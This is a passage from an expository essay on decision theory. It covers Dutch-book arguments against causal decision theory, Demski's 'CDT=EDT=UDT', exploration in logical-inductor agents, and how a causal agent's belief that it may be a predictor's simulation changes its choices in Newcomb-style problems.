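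A deeper reply is that causal expectations serve to rank options, not to forecast results. The philosopher Melissa Fusco describes the two kinds of expected utility as two ways of supposing that one performs an act, and notes that philosophers widely connect the evidential way with learning. On this view, the agent in the 5% example uses the $59,000 figure only to rank its options, and does not believe that it would find that much on average if it one-boxed. This answers the charge that causal agents hold false beliefs, including the complaint about the coin-matching game. The agent still loses money, however, because it also ranks keeping and selling the contract by causal expectations, and so sells.

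One could also close the gap by changing the causal agent. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses philosophers who think a deliberating agent should regard her acts as evidentially independent of the past. Such an agent's expectations would not differ in a way that a bookmaker could exploit. But she would have to ignore the predictor's record, and her beliefs would be wrong in just the cases where that record matters.

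Defenders can accept the loss and argue that agents often judge the same choice differently at different times. Before the prediction, a causal agent would pay to commit to one-boxing, but afterwards it two-boxes. Evidential agents in Transparent Newcomb would likewise pay to commit to one-boxing until they see the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in those cases something happens between the two judgements, such as the prediction or the sight of the money. Nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The causal buyer's view changes only because Tuesday is when he makes the choice.

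Schwarz reports a related argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. Two-boxers rely on the principle that one should not choose an act known to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports extending it to sequences of choices. Paying on Monday violates the extended principle, because refusing twice is certain to be 20 cents better.

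However, Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a dynamic case in which evidential agents predictably do worse than causal agents, and argues that for almost any two decision theories, each will do better than the other in some case.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider ways to amend CDT. Requiring choices to be ratifiable does not help a buyer who has no unpredictable coin, since he would want to change his mind after deciding on either box or on neither. A causal agent that follows the policy it would have chosen on Monday avoids the 20-cent fee, but it still buys a box when there is only one decision. It also behaves oddly in Newcomb's problem, where it would one-box if it had made even a trivial choice before the predictor studied it, such as whether to eat a peppermint, but otherwise might not. A more promising amendment lets the agent consider several probability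 distributions and judge each option by the distribution under which it does worst. Such an agent refuses both boxes, since either might be the empty one, and still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Demski's change of mind

In January 2019, soon after devising the bets, Demski published *CDT=EDT=UDT*. He had believed that the two theories give the same expectations, and had blamed any bad results on a separate failure to plan ahead. When he questioned this view, he concluded that it was "very likely wrong".

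One reason was that all his arguments, including the Dutch book and the theorem about agents that know their own policies, had assumed non-zero probabilities for actions. Exploration cannot always guarantee this, as he shows with a perfect predictor in Transparent Newcomb. She first simulates the agent, including its random choices, looking at two full boxes. She then fills the large box if the simulated agent takes only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A real agent therefore never takes both boxes when both are full, however often it explores, so P1 fails for that observation.

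A logical-inductor agent therefore never gets data on taking both full boxes, so it can believe anything about the result. If it starts out expecting a very good result, it will take both whenever it chooses deliberately, so it will see full boxes only in rounds when exploration makes it take one. It becomes almost certain that it takes only one box when it sees full boxes, although its rule is to take both.

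The Dutch book makes an agent lose money if it judges an action differently before and during the decision. But both CDT and EDT are inconsistent over time in some problems, and Demski saw no reason to object only to the kind of inconsistency that affects CDT. To avoid every such inconsistency, an agent should choose its whole policy in advance and keep to it, as *updateless decision theory* (UDT) recommends. Such an agent refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail and one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

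Demski has since added a note that he no longer endorses the direction the essay advocates, though he stands by most of its observations. He makes a more modest claim with his later, general version of the Dutch book than he did in his early arguments. He presents it as a constraint on causal expectations, which should match the conditional ones wherever an action has positive probability, rather than as a case for preferring EDT.

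### A causal agent that may be a simulation

*CDT=EDT=UDT* suggests that an agent looking at full boxes should allow for the possibility that it is the one being simulated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what follows for a causal agent. In ordinary Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor forecasts by running a simulation, and the agent thinks it equally likely that it is the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes her to fill the box, which is worth $1,000,000. If it is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. One-boxing therefore leads by

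0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The agent needs only about a 0.1% chance of being the simulation for one-boxing to come out ahead.

They extend this to a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. On heads she decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should give to being the simulation. Some keep the chance of tails at one half and divide it equally between the simulated and the real agent, which gives 1/4. Others treat the three possible situations, one after heads and two after tails, as equally likely, which gives 1/3. The expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by $249,250 on the first answer and by about $332,667 on the second.

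An exploring agent could not learn this from its own record. Suppose the simulation follows the agent's policy but draws its own random bits. In the rounds that the real agent remembers, the contents of the box do not depend on what its device picks, and two-boxing averages $1,000 more. One-boxing helps only inside the simulation, and, as Demski notes of his own example, the simulation shuts down without sending any information back. The agent therefore needs a belief about how the predictor works that it cannot get from exploration.

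Cooper and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of predictors, suitable beliefs about being simulated make the policy that is best in advance acceptable under CDT, but worse policies may be acceptable too. In an example from a reader of Demski's essay, a driver passes two junctions that look identical. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If she is sure that she always leaves, she will conclude that she is at the first junction. Driving on just this once would then mean leaving at the second and getting nothing, so she leaves, although never leaving would be worth twice as much. The method also requires the prediction to vary continuously with the agent's policy. For some predictors that lack this property, Cooper and colleagues show that no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always reconcile CDT with the best policy.
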